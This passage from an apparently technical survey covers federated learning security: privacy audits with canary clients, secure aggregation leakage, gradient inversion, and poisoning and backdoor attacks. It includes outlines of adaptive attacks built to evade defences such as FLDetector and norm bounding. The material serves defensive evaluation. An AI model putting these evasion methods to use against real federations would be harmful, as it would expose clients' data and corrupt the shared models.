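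*PrivacyGuard* (2025), an audit toolkit, includes a method that uses the upper end of the confidence interval instead. This is a cautious choice for an operator who wants early warning of leakage, but it does not prove that the leakage occurred. Two audits of the same system can therefore report different "empirical epsilons", and readers need to know which end of the interval each audit used.

### Auditing a federation in one training run

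Classic audits train the model thousands of times. Federated training can take weeks and uses the clients' own devices, so Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-Shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, designed an audit that runs during normal training:

1. The tester adds canary clients, typically 1,000. Each draws one random direction $c_i$ in the space of the model's $d$ parameters. Whenever it takes part, it sends a vector of length $S$ in that direction instead of a real update.
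2. The server trains as usual, with clipping and noise.
3. After training, the tester computes the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model $\theta_T$:

$$g_i = \frac{\langle c_i, \theta_T \rangle}{\|\theta_T\|}$$

4. The tester fits a Gaussian (bell curve) to these cosines, using their mean and standard deviation.
5. The comparison is a canary that took no part. This needs no experiment, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed vector. Its cosine follows a Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/d$.
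6. The estimate is the smallest epsilon for which the two curves satisfy the definition at the chosen $\delta$.

In a model with a million parameters, the cosines of absent canaries have a standard deviation of 0.001. If the cosines of present canaries are equally spread out and $\delta$ is one in a million, an epsilon of 1 corresponds to a gap of 0.24 standard deviations between the two means, and an epsilon of 10 corresponds to a gap of 1.85. A single canary is not enough to detect the smaller gap, but 1,000 canaries are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.03 standard deviations.

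Andrew and colleagues first checked the method on a single noisy sum, for which the true epsilon is known. These are averages and standard deviations over 50 simulations:

| True epsilon | Estimate in 10,000 dimensions | Estimate in 10 million dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.98 ± 0.41 | 1.00 ± 0.07 |
| 3.0 | 3.00 ± 0.46 | 3.00 ± 0.08 |
| 10.0 | 9.89 ± 0.71 | 10.0 ± 0.10 |

The number of canaries also rose, from 100 to about 3,160, because it was set to the square root of the dimension. This increase alone would shrink the sampling error by a factor of 5.6, so the extra canaries probably account for most of the improvement. An operator who audits a large model with few canaries shouldn't expect the precision in the last column.

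They then trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. Each of 341,000 clients took part once. One version of the attack used only the final model, while the other used the change in the model in every round and took each canary's highest cosine.

| Noise multiplier | Proven epsilon | Estimate, all rounds visible | Estimate, final model only |
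|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clipping only) | No limit | 45,800 | 4.60 |
| 0.0496 | 300 | 382 | 1.97 |
| 0.0986 | 100 | 89.4 | 1.18 |
| 0.2317 | 30 | 2.69 | 0.57 |

At low noise, the estimated epsilon was much higher with access to every round than with access to only the final model. Results on handwritten characters followed the same pattern. With a proven epsilon of 12.0, the estimates were 1.50 for all rounds and 0.74 for the final model. The estimates also rose sharply when each canary took part two, four or eight times.

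The canaries lowered the word model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Adding noise lowered it much more, from 25.3% to 20.6%, with a proven epsilon of 28.9, which is a very weak privacy guarantee. A production system with millions of clients could get a stronger guarantee with less loss of accuracy, because it can spread the noise over more clients in each round.

### Why the estimate is not a guarantee

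A low estimate shows that this attack would struggle, but a different attack might do better. Andrew and colleagues say their figure is not a formal bound on the worst case. They argue that the attack is strong because it nearly reaches the proven limit when the attacker sees all rounds and the noise is low.

The estimate can also be too high. The table's estimate of 382 is above the proven upper limit of 300, so it must exceed the true epsilon unless the proof or the code is wrong. The likely reason is that the definition depends on events with a probability of around $\delta$, here slightly less than one in a million. A sample of 1,000 canaries contains almost no information about events that rare, so the method relies on the fitted Gaussian to predict them.

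CANIFE, an earlier federated audit, seems instead to underestimate epsilon. On small images of clothing, it estimated 0.88, while a direct attack showed that the value was probably at least 1.82. Andrew and colleagues estimated 6.8, but the true value could be anywhere from 1.82 to the proven upper limit of 34.5.

Gaps this wide arise partly because the proof assumes an attacker who knows everyone else's data and sees every intermediate model. For the word model, it also assumes that the attacker knows the round in which the target took part, but neither version of the attack uses that knowledge. If outsiders get only the final model, the proven figure may be far too pessimistic, but nobody has a tight proof for that case. An operator also has to ensure that outsiders can't get the intermediate models, since an attacker who controls several phones could collect many of them.

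*Beyond Membership* (2025) sorts audits by the tester's access. In a white-box audit, the tester sees the intermediate models. In a hidden-state audit, the tester sees only the final model but can interfere during training. In a black-box audit, the tester inserts canaries at the start and observes how the finished model responds to them.

Recent audits of models with similar privacy guarantees have produced very different results. In *Let's Ask Gauss*, the white-box method of Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured an epsilon of about 6.7 on a model with a proven epsilon of 8, while two earlier one-run methods measured 4.7 and 3.3. The new method gets a higher figure by using each canary's full score instead of reducing it to a yes-or-no guess. *Detectability without Interference* (2026), which uses specially designed training examples as canaries, reports lower bounds of only 0.72 and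 0.98 in two tests with a proven epsilon of 10. At a proven epsilon of 1, its bounds were close to zero.

Both papers used image classifiers trained centrally on CIFAR-10, not through federated learning. An operator who used the weaker audit might conclude that a system with an epsilon of 10 leaks almost nothing, when a tester with better access might find much more leakage.

*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites evidence that models with the same proven privacy guarantee can leak very different amounts, depending on their training settings. An operator can use an audit to choose between such settings and to find bugs that a proof can't reveal, but can promise users only the proven guarantee.

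### What Google states about its keyboard

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports that Google has trained language models for its Gboard keyboard with formal privacy guarantees since 2022. Users had to trust that the server did its part, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) lists verifying the server's guarantees as an open challenge.

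*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses secure hardware on the server. Phones upload encrypted training data, and the keys are released only to programs named in a public log. Outsiders can read those programs and check how they add noise.

The paper states privacy in zCDP, a measure often written $\rho$, and not in epsilon. A standard conversion is

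$$\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

For guarantees that come from Gaussian noise alone, a sharper limit on membership inference follows directly from $\rho$:

$$\text{TPR} \le \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(\text{FPR}) + \sqrt{2\rho}\bigr)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The table applies both formulas to Google's English model, with a $\delta$ of one in 100 million chosen for illustration.

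| | Earlier production model | New system |
|---|---|---|
| zCDP, as stated by Google | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Epsilon | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| True positive rate at 0.1% false positives | At most 2.5% | At most 0.75% |
| Training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Cutting zCDP by a factor of three therefore cuts epsilon by less than a factor of two. The table also shows how loose a bound based on epsilon alone can be. At this false positive rate, an epsilon of 7.5 by itself gives no useful limit, but the sharper formula shows that the attacker can find at most one member in 40.

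In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which people changed suggestions stayed about the same. The gain came mostly from better scheduling. Under the old system, one phone could take part in up to eight of the first 5,000 rounds, because the server depended on which phones were available. The new system collects the data first and can limit each phone to three rounds, spaced far apart. To reach a zCDP of 0.232, it needs a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old system would have needed 9.54.

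But the raw data now leave the phone, though encrypted. Anyone who broke the hardware protection could read the training data directly, without gradient inversion. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses. The operator can still see which uploads each round uses, though not their contents. The system has so far trained only models with up to 10 million parameters.

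Google offers stronger guarantees for simpler tasks. In slides for a USENIX conference, it gives a user-level epsilon of 1 for label discovery, a step in its private analysis of how people use AI features.

### Secure aggregation without noise

Many federations use secure aggregation but add no noise. *FPLIER* (2026), a biomedical system, combines secure aggregation with leakage tests because strong noise might make high-dimensional biological data useless. The paper notes that secure aggregation does not replace differential privacy, which limits what anyone can learn from the sum or the finished model.

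An exact sum of updates has no finite epsilon, because an attacker who knows every update but one can subtract those from the sum to obtain the last one. Any protection the sum gives depends on the attacker not knowing the other updates.

Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?*, calculated how much protection that uncertainty provides. They used mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average. With $N$ clients and batches of $B$ records, the sum in one FedSGD round reveals at most

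$$\frac{C\,d^*}{(N-1)B} + \frac{d^*}{2} \ln\frac{N}{N-1}$$

about one client's update. Here $d^*$ is the number of independent directions in which gradients vary, and $C$ is a constant that depends on their distribution. Both terms shrink roughly in proportion to the number of clients, but leakage builds up over the rounds.

In experiments with a small image model on CIFAR-10, the estimated leakage fell below 5% of the information in a client's batch once 20 clients took part. But 5% of a batch of 40 images is as much information as two whole images contain. The formula also does not rule out membership inference, because whether someone was in the data is a single bit. With 20 clients and a $d^*$ of 10,000, the second term alone is about 370 bits, and with 1,000 clients it is still seven.

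The proof also assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution and that the server follows the protocol. If some clients share their updates with the server, only the remaining honest clients help hide one another's data.

A server that only observes can learn about individual clients by comparing sums across rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an earlier attack that estimates each client's average update and then tests it for membership. Suppose clients A, B and C each send a number that never changes. If A and B sum to 5 in one round, B and C to 7 in another, and A and C to 6 in a third, the server can work out that A sent 2, B sent 3 and C sent 4. Real updates change from round to round, so the attack recovers only approximate averages.

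Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a dishonest server can send different models to different clients, chosen so that only the target's update contributes to the securely aggregated sum. The attack works with any number of clients, even if the cryptography is perfect.

Some tests with reassuring results don't cover these attacks. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), secure aggregation lowered the precision of a membership attack from as much as 70% to about 50%. But the attacker saw only one client's encrypted message, so the result confirms that the encryption works without showing what the sum of the clients' updates reveals.

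Combining differential privacy with secure aggregation reduces the noise each client must add. If each of 100 clients had to hide its own update from the server, each would need noise with a standard deviation of $zS$, and the noise in the sum would have a standard deviation of $10\,zS$. With secure aggregation, each client can add a tenth as much, because only the total has to be noisy enough.

### Effects on poisoning

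Clipping alone limits the damage from a few malicious clients, as the norm bounding experiments showed. Adding noise also gives a guarantee against poisoning. If training has a client-level epsilon of $\varepsilon$, then $k$ malicious clients can make any outcome at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$ times as likely, plus a small term for $\delta$. Suppose epsilon is 1 and training would produce a particular harmful model 0.1% of the time by chance. One malicious client can raise that to at most 0.27%, and five can raise it to at most 15%. With seven or more, the bound exceeds 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the probability.

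*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* calls differential privacy both a strong and a weak defence against data poisoning. It works regardless of the attacker's goal, but only against a small number of attackers, and the noise it adds can make the model worse.

The guarantee also requires someone trustworthy to do the clipping and add the noise. In some federations the clients do both themselves, to protect their records from the server, and a malicious client can skip these steps. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that malicious clients in such a federation plant a stronger backdoor if they skip the noise, but several defences can detect them because their updates look different. Adding the noise weakens the backdoor but stops those defences from telling the malicious updates from honest ones.

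Li and colleagues showed that malicious clients planting a backdoor can coordinate their noise so that it disguises each update but cancels out in the sum. This gives them most of the advantages of both adding noise and leaving it out. Every countermeasure the researchers tried reduced accuracy or privacy. Testing only with attackers who follow the privacy protocol would therefore underestimate exposure to backdoors.

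If the server adds the noise after combining the updates, it can run its defences on the noise-free updates. But the clients then have to trust the server with those updates.

The right amount of noise is hard to find for either purpose. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, observe that gradients from early rounds reveal more about the training data than later ones, so a constant level of noise may be too weak at the start and needlessly harmful near the end. They recommend changing the level during training.

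## Why do studies of the same attack disagree?

Audits of systems with similar privacy guarantees can measure very different amounts of leakage, and poisoning tests disagree at least as much. Testers often run the same attack but choose different data, training methods or attackers. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences against poisoning, identified six choices that distort the results, and re-tested three defences to measure how much these choices matter.

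| Choice | Share of the 50 papers | Usual effect on the measured damage |
|---|---|---|
| Easy data, above all MNIST | About 30% | Too low |
| The same mix of data on every client | About 50% | Too low |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | Too low |
| Overall accuracy only, with no results per client | 96% | Hides harm to some clients |
| No test with large numbers of devices | 76% | Too high for a federation of phones |
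| FedSGD instead of FedAvg | About 40% | Too high if the real system uses FedAvg |

According to the survey's abstract, about 30% of the 50 papers use only MNIST, but the survey's table lists six such papers, or 12%. About 35 use MNIST in some form.

### Data that make an attack look weak

Most of the re-tests used federations of 100 to 300 clients, all taking part in every round, with 20% of them malicious. The main attack, Stat-Opt, computes the average honest update and pushes every parameter in the opposite direction. Against a trimmed mean with FedAvg, it lowered accuracy by at most two points on MNIST, but by as much as 50% on CIFAR10. A study that used only MNIST would have overestimated the protection from the trimmed mean, because accuracy held up mostly due to the task being easy.

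The results of FedRecover, which repairs a model after an attack, also vary by dataset. The server stores every update during training. Once it has identified the attackers, it replays the training without them, estimating most of the honest updates to avoid asking clients for new ones. On MNIST, the repair raised accuracy from 80% to 91%, one point below a model that was never attacked. On FEMNIST and CIFAR10, the repaired models were 11 and 19 points below models that were never attacked.

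*Defending the Edge* (2025) gives a similar example for backdoors. An attacker trying to evade the proposed defence succeeded on 10.92% of triggered inputs with CIFAR-10 but only 0.12% with MNIST. But the rate was just 0.46% with CIFAR-100, which is harder than CIFAR-10, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap.

The way testers divide the data among clients matters as well. Khan and colleagues compared two common methods on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The grouped method sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class, so clients within a group hold very similar data. The Dirichlet method draws each client's share of each class at random, so some clients hold far more data than others and many lack some classes entirely. Khan and colleagues found that this looks more like real federated data. These are the accuracies with a trimmed mean:

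| Division of the data | No attack | Stat-Opt attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped, clients nearly identical | 89% | 84% | 5 points |
| Grouped, clients very different | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Dirichlet, clients moderately different | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Dirichlet, clients very different | 86% | 59% | 27 points |

A stronger attack, Dyn-Opt, searches in each round for the largest harmful change that the aggregation rule will still accept. It lowered the accuracy in the last row to 51%, a loss of 35 points. Two papers could therefore both say they tested "heterogeneous data" with 20% malicious clients, while one reports a loss of 9 points and the other a loss of 35.

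As noted earlier, differences between honest clients make malicious updates harder to spot.

### Attacks that ignore the defence

About 40% of the surveyed papers relied on simple attacks, such as flipped labels or random noise, rather than adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. Zhang and colleagues point out that defences against data poisoning and model poisoning tend to be tested only against the kind of attack they were built to stop.

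Khan and colleagues built an adaptive attack on FLDetector, a defence that predicts each client's next update from its previous one and removes clients that keep deviating from the prediction. A malicious client can calculate the same prediction with the formula that the attacker in *ACE* used to guess the next combined update. It then sends the prediction plus a harmful part whose length equals the average gap between predicted and actual updates. If that gap is 0.3, the malicious update also differs from its prediction by 0.3, but in a direction the attacker chose.

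Under an adaptive attack by 20 malicious clients among 100, FLDetector missed all 20 on MNIST with FedSGD and wrongly removed 36 of the 80 honest clients (45%). At least some attackers escaped detection in 30 of the 32 combinations of dataset, training method and malicious share. On FEMNIST, FLDetector had already missed every attacker in an earlier test with a standard attack, so the adaptive attack was not needed.

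These detection rates don't show how much damage the missed attackers do, since attackers have to stay close to the server's prediction to avoid detection. Khan and colleagues measured one consequence of detection errors by giving FedRecover an imperfect list of attackers. An attack had lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 82% to 66%. When the list missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly included 30% of the honest clients, FedRecover raised accuracy only to 67%.

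Backdoor defences have the same weakness. *Hammer and Anvil* reports adaptive attacks on seven defences in a federation of 20 clients training on CIFAR-10. One malicious client defeated norm bounding, with an attack success rate of 90%, and Krum, with 97%. The most resistant defence, Multi-Metrics, failed against four malicious clients. Fine-tuning the shared model on clean data removed an ordinary backdoor planted by one client, but when that client enlarged its updates to embed the backdoor more deeply, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 87%.

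The attacker in these tests sees every honest update before sending its own, which is unlikely in practice. Chen and colleagues note that such an attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss its own deadline. The paper's attack on norm bounding doesn't need this advantage, because the attacker only scales its update to exactly the permitted length and needs to know nothing about the other clients. Testers should therefore report separately whether the attacker knows the defence and whether it sees the honest updates.

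### What overall accuracy hides

Only two of the 50 surveyed papers report results for individual clients. On FEMNIST with a trimmed mean, Stat-Opt lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%. This is possible because clients with more data count for more in the overall figure. For example, if one client has 80% accuracy on 300 test images and four others each have 45% accuracy on 50 images, overall accuracy is (240 + 90) / 500 = 66%.

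Uneven classes can even reverse a conclusion. Khan and colleagues trained on CIFAR10 twice, once with all the data and once after removing 90% of the examples from every class but one:

| | Balanced classes | One dominant class |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy, no attack | 70.8% | 68% |
| Overall accuracy, attacked | 42.7% | 48% |
| Average of the ten class accuracies, no attack | 70.8% | 52% |
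| Average of the ten class accuracies, attacked | 42.7% | 27% |

Under attack, the model with one dominant class has higher overall accuracy than the balanced one but a much lower average accuracy across classes. The dominant class kept an accuracy of 64.3%, while the average for the other nine fell from about 48% to 23%. In a hospital federation where most patients are healthy, the rare classes may be the diseases that the model is supposed to find.

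### Attackers that are too strong

The choices described so far mostly make an attack look less harmful than it could be. Studies can also exaggerate exposure by assuming a large share of malicious clients and guaranteed participation. A 20% share would mean tens of thousands of phones in a large federation, and only 24% of the surveyed papers test anything resembling a federation that large.

Khan and colleagues did so with posts from Stack Overflow, divided among 342,477 clients. The server picked 50 per round for 1,500 rounds and used plain averaging. Stat-Opt did serious harm when 20% of clients were malicious but had no effect at low shares. (The paper puts the limit at 5% in one sentence and 2% in another.)

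The result is hard to reconcile with *Back to the Drawing Board*, which shares an author with this study. If 2% of the Stack Overflow clients are malicious, they send about 1,500 updates over the whole run. In the 2021 experiments, an average of 2.5 malicious updates lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by up to ten points, also under plain averaging. Khan and colleagues mention the difference and recommend testing on data designed for federated learning. But the attacks differed too. The 2021 attackers enlarged their updates enormously, which a plain average does nothing to limit. The server in the Stack Overflow test also used FedAdam, whose rescaling of updates may have weakened the attack. The test shows that Stat-Opt failed in this set-up, which is much weaker evidence than its heading, "Mean AGR is robust on a large scale", suggests. (An AGR is an aggregation rule.)

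Testing on a small federation can also make a defence look more effective than it would be in a large one. FLDetector and FedRecover both need a history of each client's updates, which a server can't build up if most phones take part only once. FedRecover also needed about 200 gigabytes of storage for 1,000 rounds on MNIST. Realistic participation therefore makes both attack and defence harder, and tests with *BackFed* found failures in leading backdoor defences under those conditions.

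### One attack, two conclusions

The original FedRecover study tested the Stat-Opt attack on MNIST with FedSGD. Over 2,000 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues ran the same attack on the same dataset with FedAvg, which needed only 50 rounds, and accuracy fell from 98% to 96%.

| | FedSGD, 2,000 rounds | FedAvg, 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without the attack | 4% | 2% |
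| Error rate with the attack | 19% | 4% |
| Accuracy lost | 15 points | 2 points |
| Reasonable conclusion | The operator needs a way to repair the model | There is little to repair |

Neither study made a mistake. They measured exposure, $X(T, D, h)$, with the same attack and metric but in different deployments $D$, so their results don't contradict each other.

Khan and colleagues attribute the gap between FedSGD and FedAvg to speed, since an attacker has less time to do damage when training finishes sooner. Twenty malicious clients can send 40,000 updates in 2,000 rounds and 1,000 in 50 rounds. But honest clients also send fewer updates in a shorter run, so the malicious share stays the same. Khan and colleagues also tuned FedAvg for accuracy while keeping FedSGD close to the settings of earlier papers, so their comparison changed several things at once. Tuning both methods equally carefully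 and recording the damage after every round would help show whether speed explains the gap.

They call FedSGD a pitfall because it converges slowly, but an operator who uses it should still plan for the 15-point loss. Some operators may have good reason to use it, given Chai and colleagues' doubts about FedAvg on varied data.

How useful FedRecover appears depends on what it is compared with, as well as on the training method. It looks useful compared with a damaged model, but the operator could also retrain from scratch with only the honest clients. In one test where both approaches used the same number of real client updates, retraining reached about 80% accuracy and FedRecover about 76%.

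Several distortions can affect one study at once. In the survey's table, 16 of the 20 papers that use FedSGD also give every client the same mix of data. FedSGD tends to increase the measured damage, while using the same mix tends to reduce it, so a reader can't tell whether the published number is too high or too low.

### The same problems in privacy tests

Researchers who study gradient inversion have often given their attackers information that a real attacker might lack. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that Geiping and colleagues' attack relied on the attacker knowing the images' labels and the mean and variance that the client's network had used to normalise the batch. Without the mean and variance, the attack lost some of the detail in a batch of 16 small photographs and could not produce a recognisable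 version of a single large one. Reconstructions were also worse without the labels, which are hard to infer when several images in a batch share the same label.

Whether the batch statistics are an unfair advantage depends on what clients send. Many networks keep a running average of these statistics, made up of 90% of the old value and 10% of the current batch's. If a client uploads the new average, the server can compute

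$$\text{batch value} = 10 \times \text{new average} - 9 \times \text{old average}$$

because it sent out the old average itself. If the average rises from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch value was 5.3 − 4.5 = 0.8. Valadi and colleagues used this to improve their attack's similarity score on one network from 0.030 to 0.054. The trick is exact only when the client takes a single local step, but in that case a server gets for free what Huang and colleagues considered a strong assumption.

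Disagreements can also come from how testers vary a setting. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: On Gradient Leakage in Federated Learning*, concluded that image inversion fails after a few local steps. In Guo and colleagues' tests, described earlier, going from one pass over the data to five made no difference to an attacker who knew the training settings. Du and colleagues ran two tests:

- **More steps on the same images.** The attacker treated the whole update as one gradient. With four small photographs, the LPIPS distance rose from 0.02 after one step to 0.25 after eight. (They consider an image unrecognisable above 0.1.) Guo and colleagues' attack also did badly when it made this simplification.
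- **More steps on more images.** The attacker knew the settings, but each extra step used a new batch. Ten steps with batches of four meant reconstructing 40 images instead of four, so the test can't separate the effect of extra steps from that of extra data.

The two studies' results therefore conflict less than their conclusions do. An operator whose clients train with many passes over a few images should give more weight to Guo and colleagues' result.

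Results also depend on the stage of training. Du and colleagues attacked nine image models throughout 100 rounds of training and found that the attack worked only early on. For one model, VGG-11, the PSNR stayed below 10 after about 15 rounds, which means a typical error of more than 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A test on an untrained model therefore exaggerates the risk to a client that joins in round 50. But it is a fair test for a client that takes part from the first round, because the server can keep the early updates and attack those.

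Small batches also favour the attacker, so they test a defence more strictly than an attack. *CENSOR* (2025) deliberately tests its defence with a batch size of one. If the defence withstands the attacks there, it should also withstand them with larger batches. A paper that demonstrates an attack only at a batch size of one shows much less about ordinary training.

An attack can fail because the tester's arithmetic isn't precise enough. When Valadi and colleagues attacked YOLOv8-nano, a small object detector, the score that guides the search varied by only about $10^{-10}$ between random noise and the true image. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, too few to capture such small differences, and the attack returned a uniform image. In double precision, it recovered faint but visible structure. This happened only when clients normalised with fixed values, which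 they don't usually do when training this detector, but a tester working in single precision would have wrongly called that configuration safe.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) argues that earlier tests often overstated LiRA's success because testers attacked models that were overconfident about their training data, assumed that half the candidates were members, and set the attack's threshold using the target's own data. A real attacker could set the threshold that way only if they already knew who some of the members were. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it using shadow models and assume that at most 10% of candidates are members. They also check whether the attack identifies the same people when training is repeated with a different random seed.

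Researchers usually choose how to divide the data among clients in federated studies, and de Carvalho Bertoli recommends independent benchmarks to avoid bias from that choice. Drawing members and non-members from different hospitals can also make an attack appear to succeed, as the heart disease test showed.

### What a report must state

A number from one study can be compared with a number from another only if both reports give at least the following:

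| Subject | Minimum information |
|---|---|
| Federation | Total clients, clients per round, how the server picks them, number of rounds |
| Data and model | Dataset, examples per client, how the tester divided the data (with the setting used), model design and starting weights |
| Training | FedAvg or FedSGD, local steps, batch size, learning rates |
| Protection | Aggregation rule, size limits, noise, secure aggregation, and accuracy with the protection but no attack |
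| Attacker's position | Client or server, number of malicious clients, real or fake, how often they take part |
| Attacker's knowledge | Shared model, honest updates, defence, labels, batch statistics, training settings |
| Attack | Method and strength, and whether the tester adapted it to the defence |
| Result | Exact metric, value without the attack, round or rounds measured, spread over repeated runs |
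| Uneven harm | Results for the worst-affected clients and classes, or for the most exposed records |
| Membership tests only | Source and number of non-members, share of members, false positive rate, how the tester set the threshold |

For gradient inversion, Du and colleagues rank the attacker's knowledge on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 0 covers only the update, the model, and the number and size of the records. Level 3 adds the client's training settings, level 4 adds batch statistics, and level 5 lets the server tamper with training. The scale is a useful shorthand but can't replace a full description of what the attacker knows, because the levels don't always match how hard the information is to get. In many federations, for instance, the server chooses the training settings, which Du and colleagues say it usually lacks.

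A defence's accuracy and efficiency belong in the report because a defence can always stop an attack by making the model useless. Chai and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy, efficiency, security and privacy together, since a method that is better on one may be worse on the others.

In Khan and colleagues' MNIST experiment, 20 of 100 clients were malicious in all 50 rounds of FedAvg and could see the honest updates. They lowered the accuracy of a trimmed-mean model from 98% to 96%. Those conditions don't match a phone keyboard's, so the figure doesn't apply there. The gap between two reports' numbers estimates the effect of one row of the table only if the reports match in every other row. Otherwise, readers can't tell which difference caused the gap.

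## How does exposure change as clients and training goals change?

A federation that repeats a test can get a different result, because exposure depends on the deployment. Clients join and leave, their data shift, and the operator may adopt a new model or training goal. A single change can raise exposure to one threat and lower it to another.

### Clients that join, leave or drop out

The table assumes the attacker keeps the same number of clients. If honest clients join instead of leaving, the effects in the first row reverse.

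| Change | What gets worse | What gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients leave | Each malicious client has more weight, and fewer other updates mask each honest one | Very little |
| The server picks more clients per round | Attackers get into more rounds, and each client uses up its privacy guarantee faster | Rounds in which attackers far exceed their expected share become rarer |
| Honest clients drop out mid-round | The malicious share of that round rises, and fewer updates mask each other | Very little |
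| Clients join late | A new attacker can strike shortly before release | Image inversion works less well on a client that sends its first update late |
| Data become more uneven | Malicious updates look more like honest ones, and hidden attributes are easier to infer | Images that share a label are harder to reconstruct |

The proven bounds show how large the first effect can be. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ is at most 0.84. If 50 honest clients leave, this bound rises to $6 \times \tfrac{10}{30} \times (1 + \tfrac{10}{30}) \approx 2.7$. The limit on the squared error therefore more than triples, even though the attackers have not changed.

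Some defences are much more sensitive than others to the share of malicious clients. Zhang and colleagues used FLPoison, the benchmark they built for their *SoK*, to raise that share from 10% to 48% in a 50-client federation. On MNIST, average accuracy fell by about 35 points with Krum but by only about one point with FLTrust, which compares each update with one that the server computes on its own clean data.

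Picking more clients per round has mixed effects. Suppose 10% of a very large federation is malicious, and the server uses a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom fifth of the values. With 10 clients per round, 7% of rounds include three or more attackers, which is too many for the trimming. With 100, the trimming can handle up to 20 attackers, and only 0.08% of rounds include more. But the chance that a round includes at least one attacker rises from 65% to almost 100%, which matters more if the server uses plain averaging.

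Dropouts can weaken differential privacy when clients add the noise themselves. Suppose each of 100 clients adds noise with a tenth of the standard deviation that the sum needs, and 36 of them drop out. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{64}/10 = 0.8$ times the planned one. The round's privacy loss in zCDP is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it rises by 56%. To prevent this, each client has to add more noise than full attendance would require.

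### Uneven data change which attack is worst

FLPoison is the broadest test of how differences between clients affect poisoning. It covers 2,040 combinations of 15 attacks, 17 defences, two datasets, two training methods and two ways of dividing the data, one even and one moderately uneven. Every client took part in every round. The software supports three training methods, but the tests use only FedSGD and FedOpt, a version of FedAvg in which the server has its own learning rate. Zhang and colleagues set that rate to 1 and weighted all clients equally. With plain averaging, these settings make FedOpt produce the same model as equally weighted FedAvg, so the tests in effect compare FedSGD with FedAvg.

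The accuracies are averages across the defences, for MNIST with FedSGD. Rank 1 is the most damaging of the eight attacks designed to lower accuracy.

| Attack | Even data | Rank | Uneven data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.9% | | 93.7% | |
| Sign flipping | 51.5% | 1 | 42.3% | 5 |
| Random noise | 58.0% | 2 | 66.2% | 7 |
| MinMax | 87.2% | 5 | 27.6% | 2 |
| MinSum | 87.9% | 6 | 26.0% | 1 |
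| A Little Is Enough | 88.7% | 7 | 31.6% | 3 |

MinSum went from one of the weakest attacks to the strongest because it can send more harmful updates when honest clients' updates differ more. A related attack, MinMax, shows this more simply. It sends the most harmful update that is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. If three honest clients send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the attacker can go only 0.1 below their average. If they send 0.5, 1.1 and 1.7, the attacker can go 0.6 below. MinSum applies a similar limit to the sum of squared distances.

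The reversal did not happen on CIFAR-10, where random noise and the Fang attack, which is designed to get past Krum, were the two most damaging attacks with FedSGD on both even and uneven data. Attacks usually look weak on MNIST, but MinSum looked far stronger there than on CIFAR-10 when FedOpt was used with uneven data. Average accuracy under MinSum was then 25% on MNIST and 71% on CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise and sign-flipping attacks work better on even data because they affect all clients' progress alike. Their results support this for noise but not for sign flipping, which caused a 45-point drop on MNIST when the data was even and a 51-point drop when it was uneven.

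The ranking of defences also depends on the training method. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other. Against the same eight attacks on uneven MNIST data, it ranked second of the 17 defences with FedSGD, at 81% accuracy, and second to last with FedOpt, at 42%. FLTrust stayed at 88% or above in all four MNIST settings, but it needs clean data on the server to compare updates with, which many servers don't have. With FedSGD and uneven data, the trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging, at 40% compared with 47%.

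For backdoors, Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend. Uneven MNIST data lowered the success rate of a rare-input backdoor from 71% to 32% with FedSGD but raised it from 58% to 79% with FedOpt, so an operator who changes the training method can't assume that an earlier result about uneven data still applies. These rates are also averages over defences that behave very differently, so operators should look up the result for the defence they use.

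### How long a backdoor lasts

An attacker may take part for only a few rounds, and users may get a model from a much later round. Durability is how long a backdoor keeps working after the attacker's last update. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), one client planted a backdoor in a single round. Its success rate jumped to almost 100% and then gradually declined as honest clients continued training.

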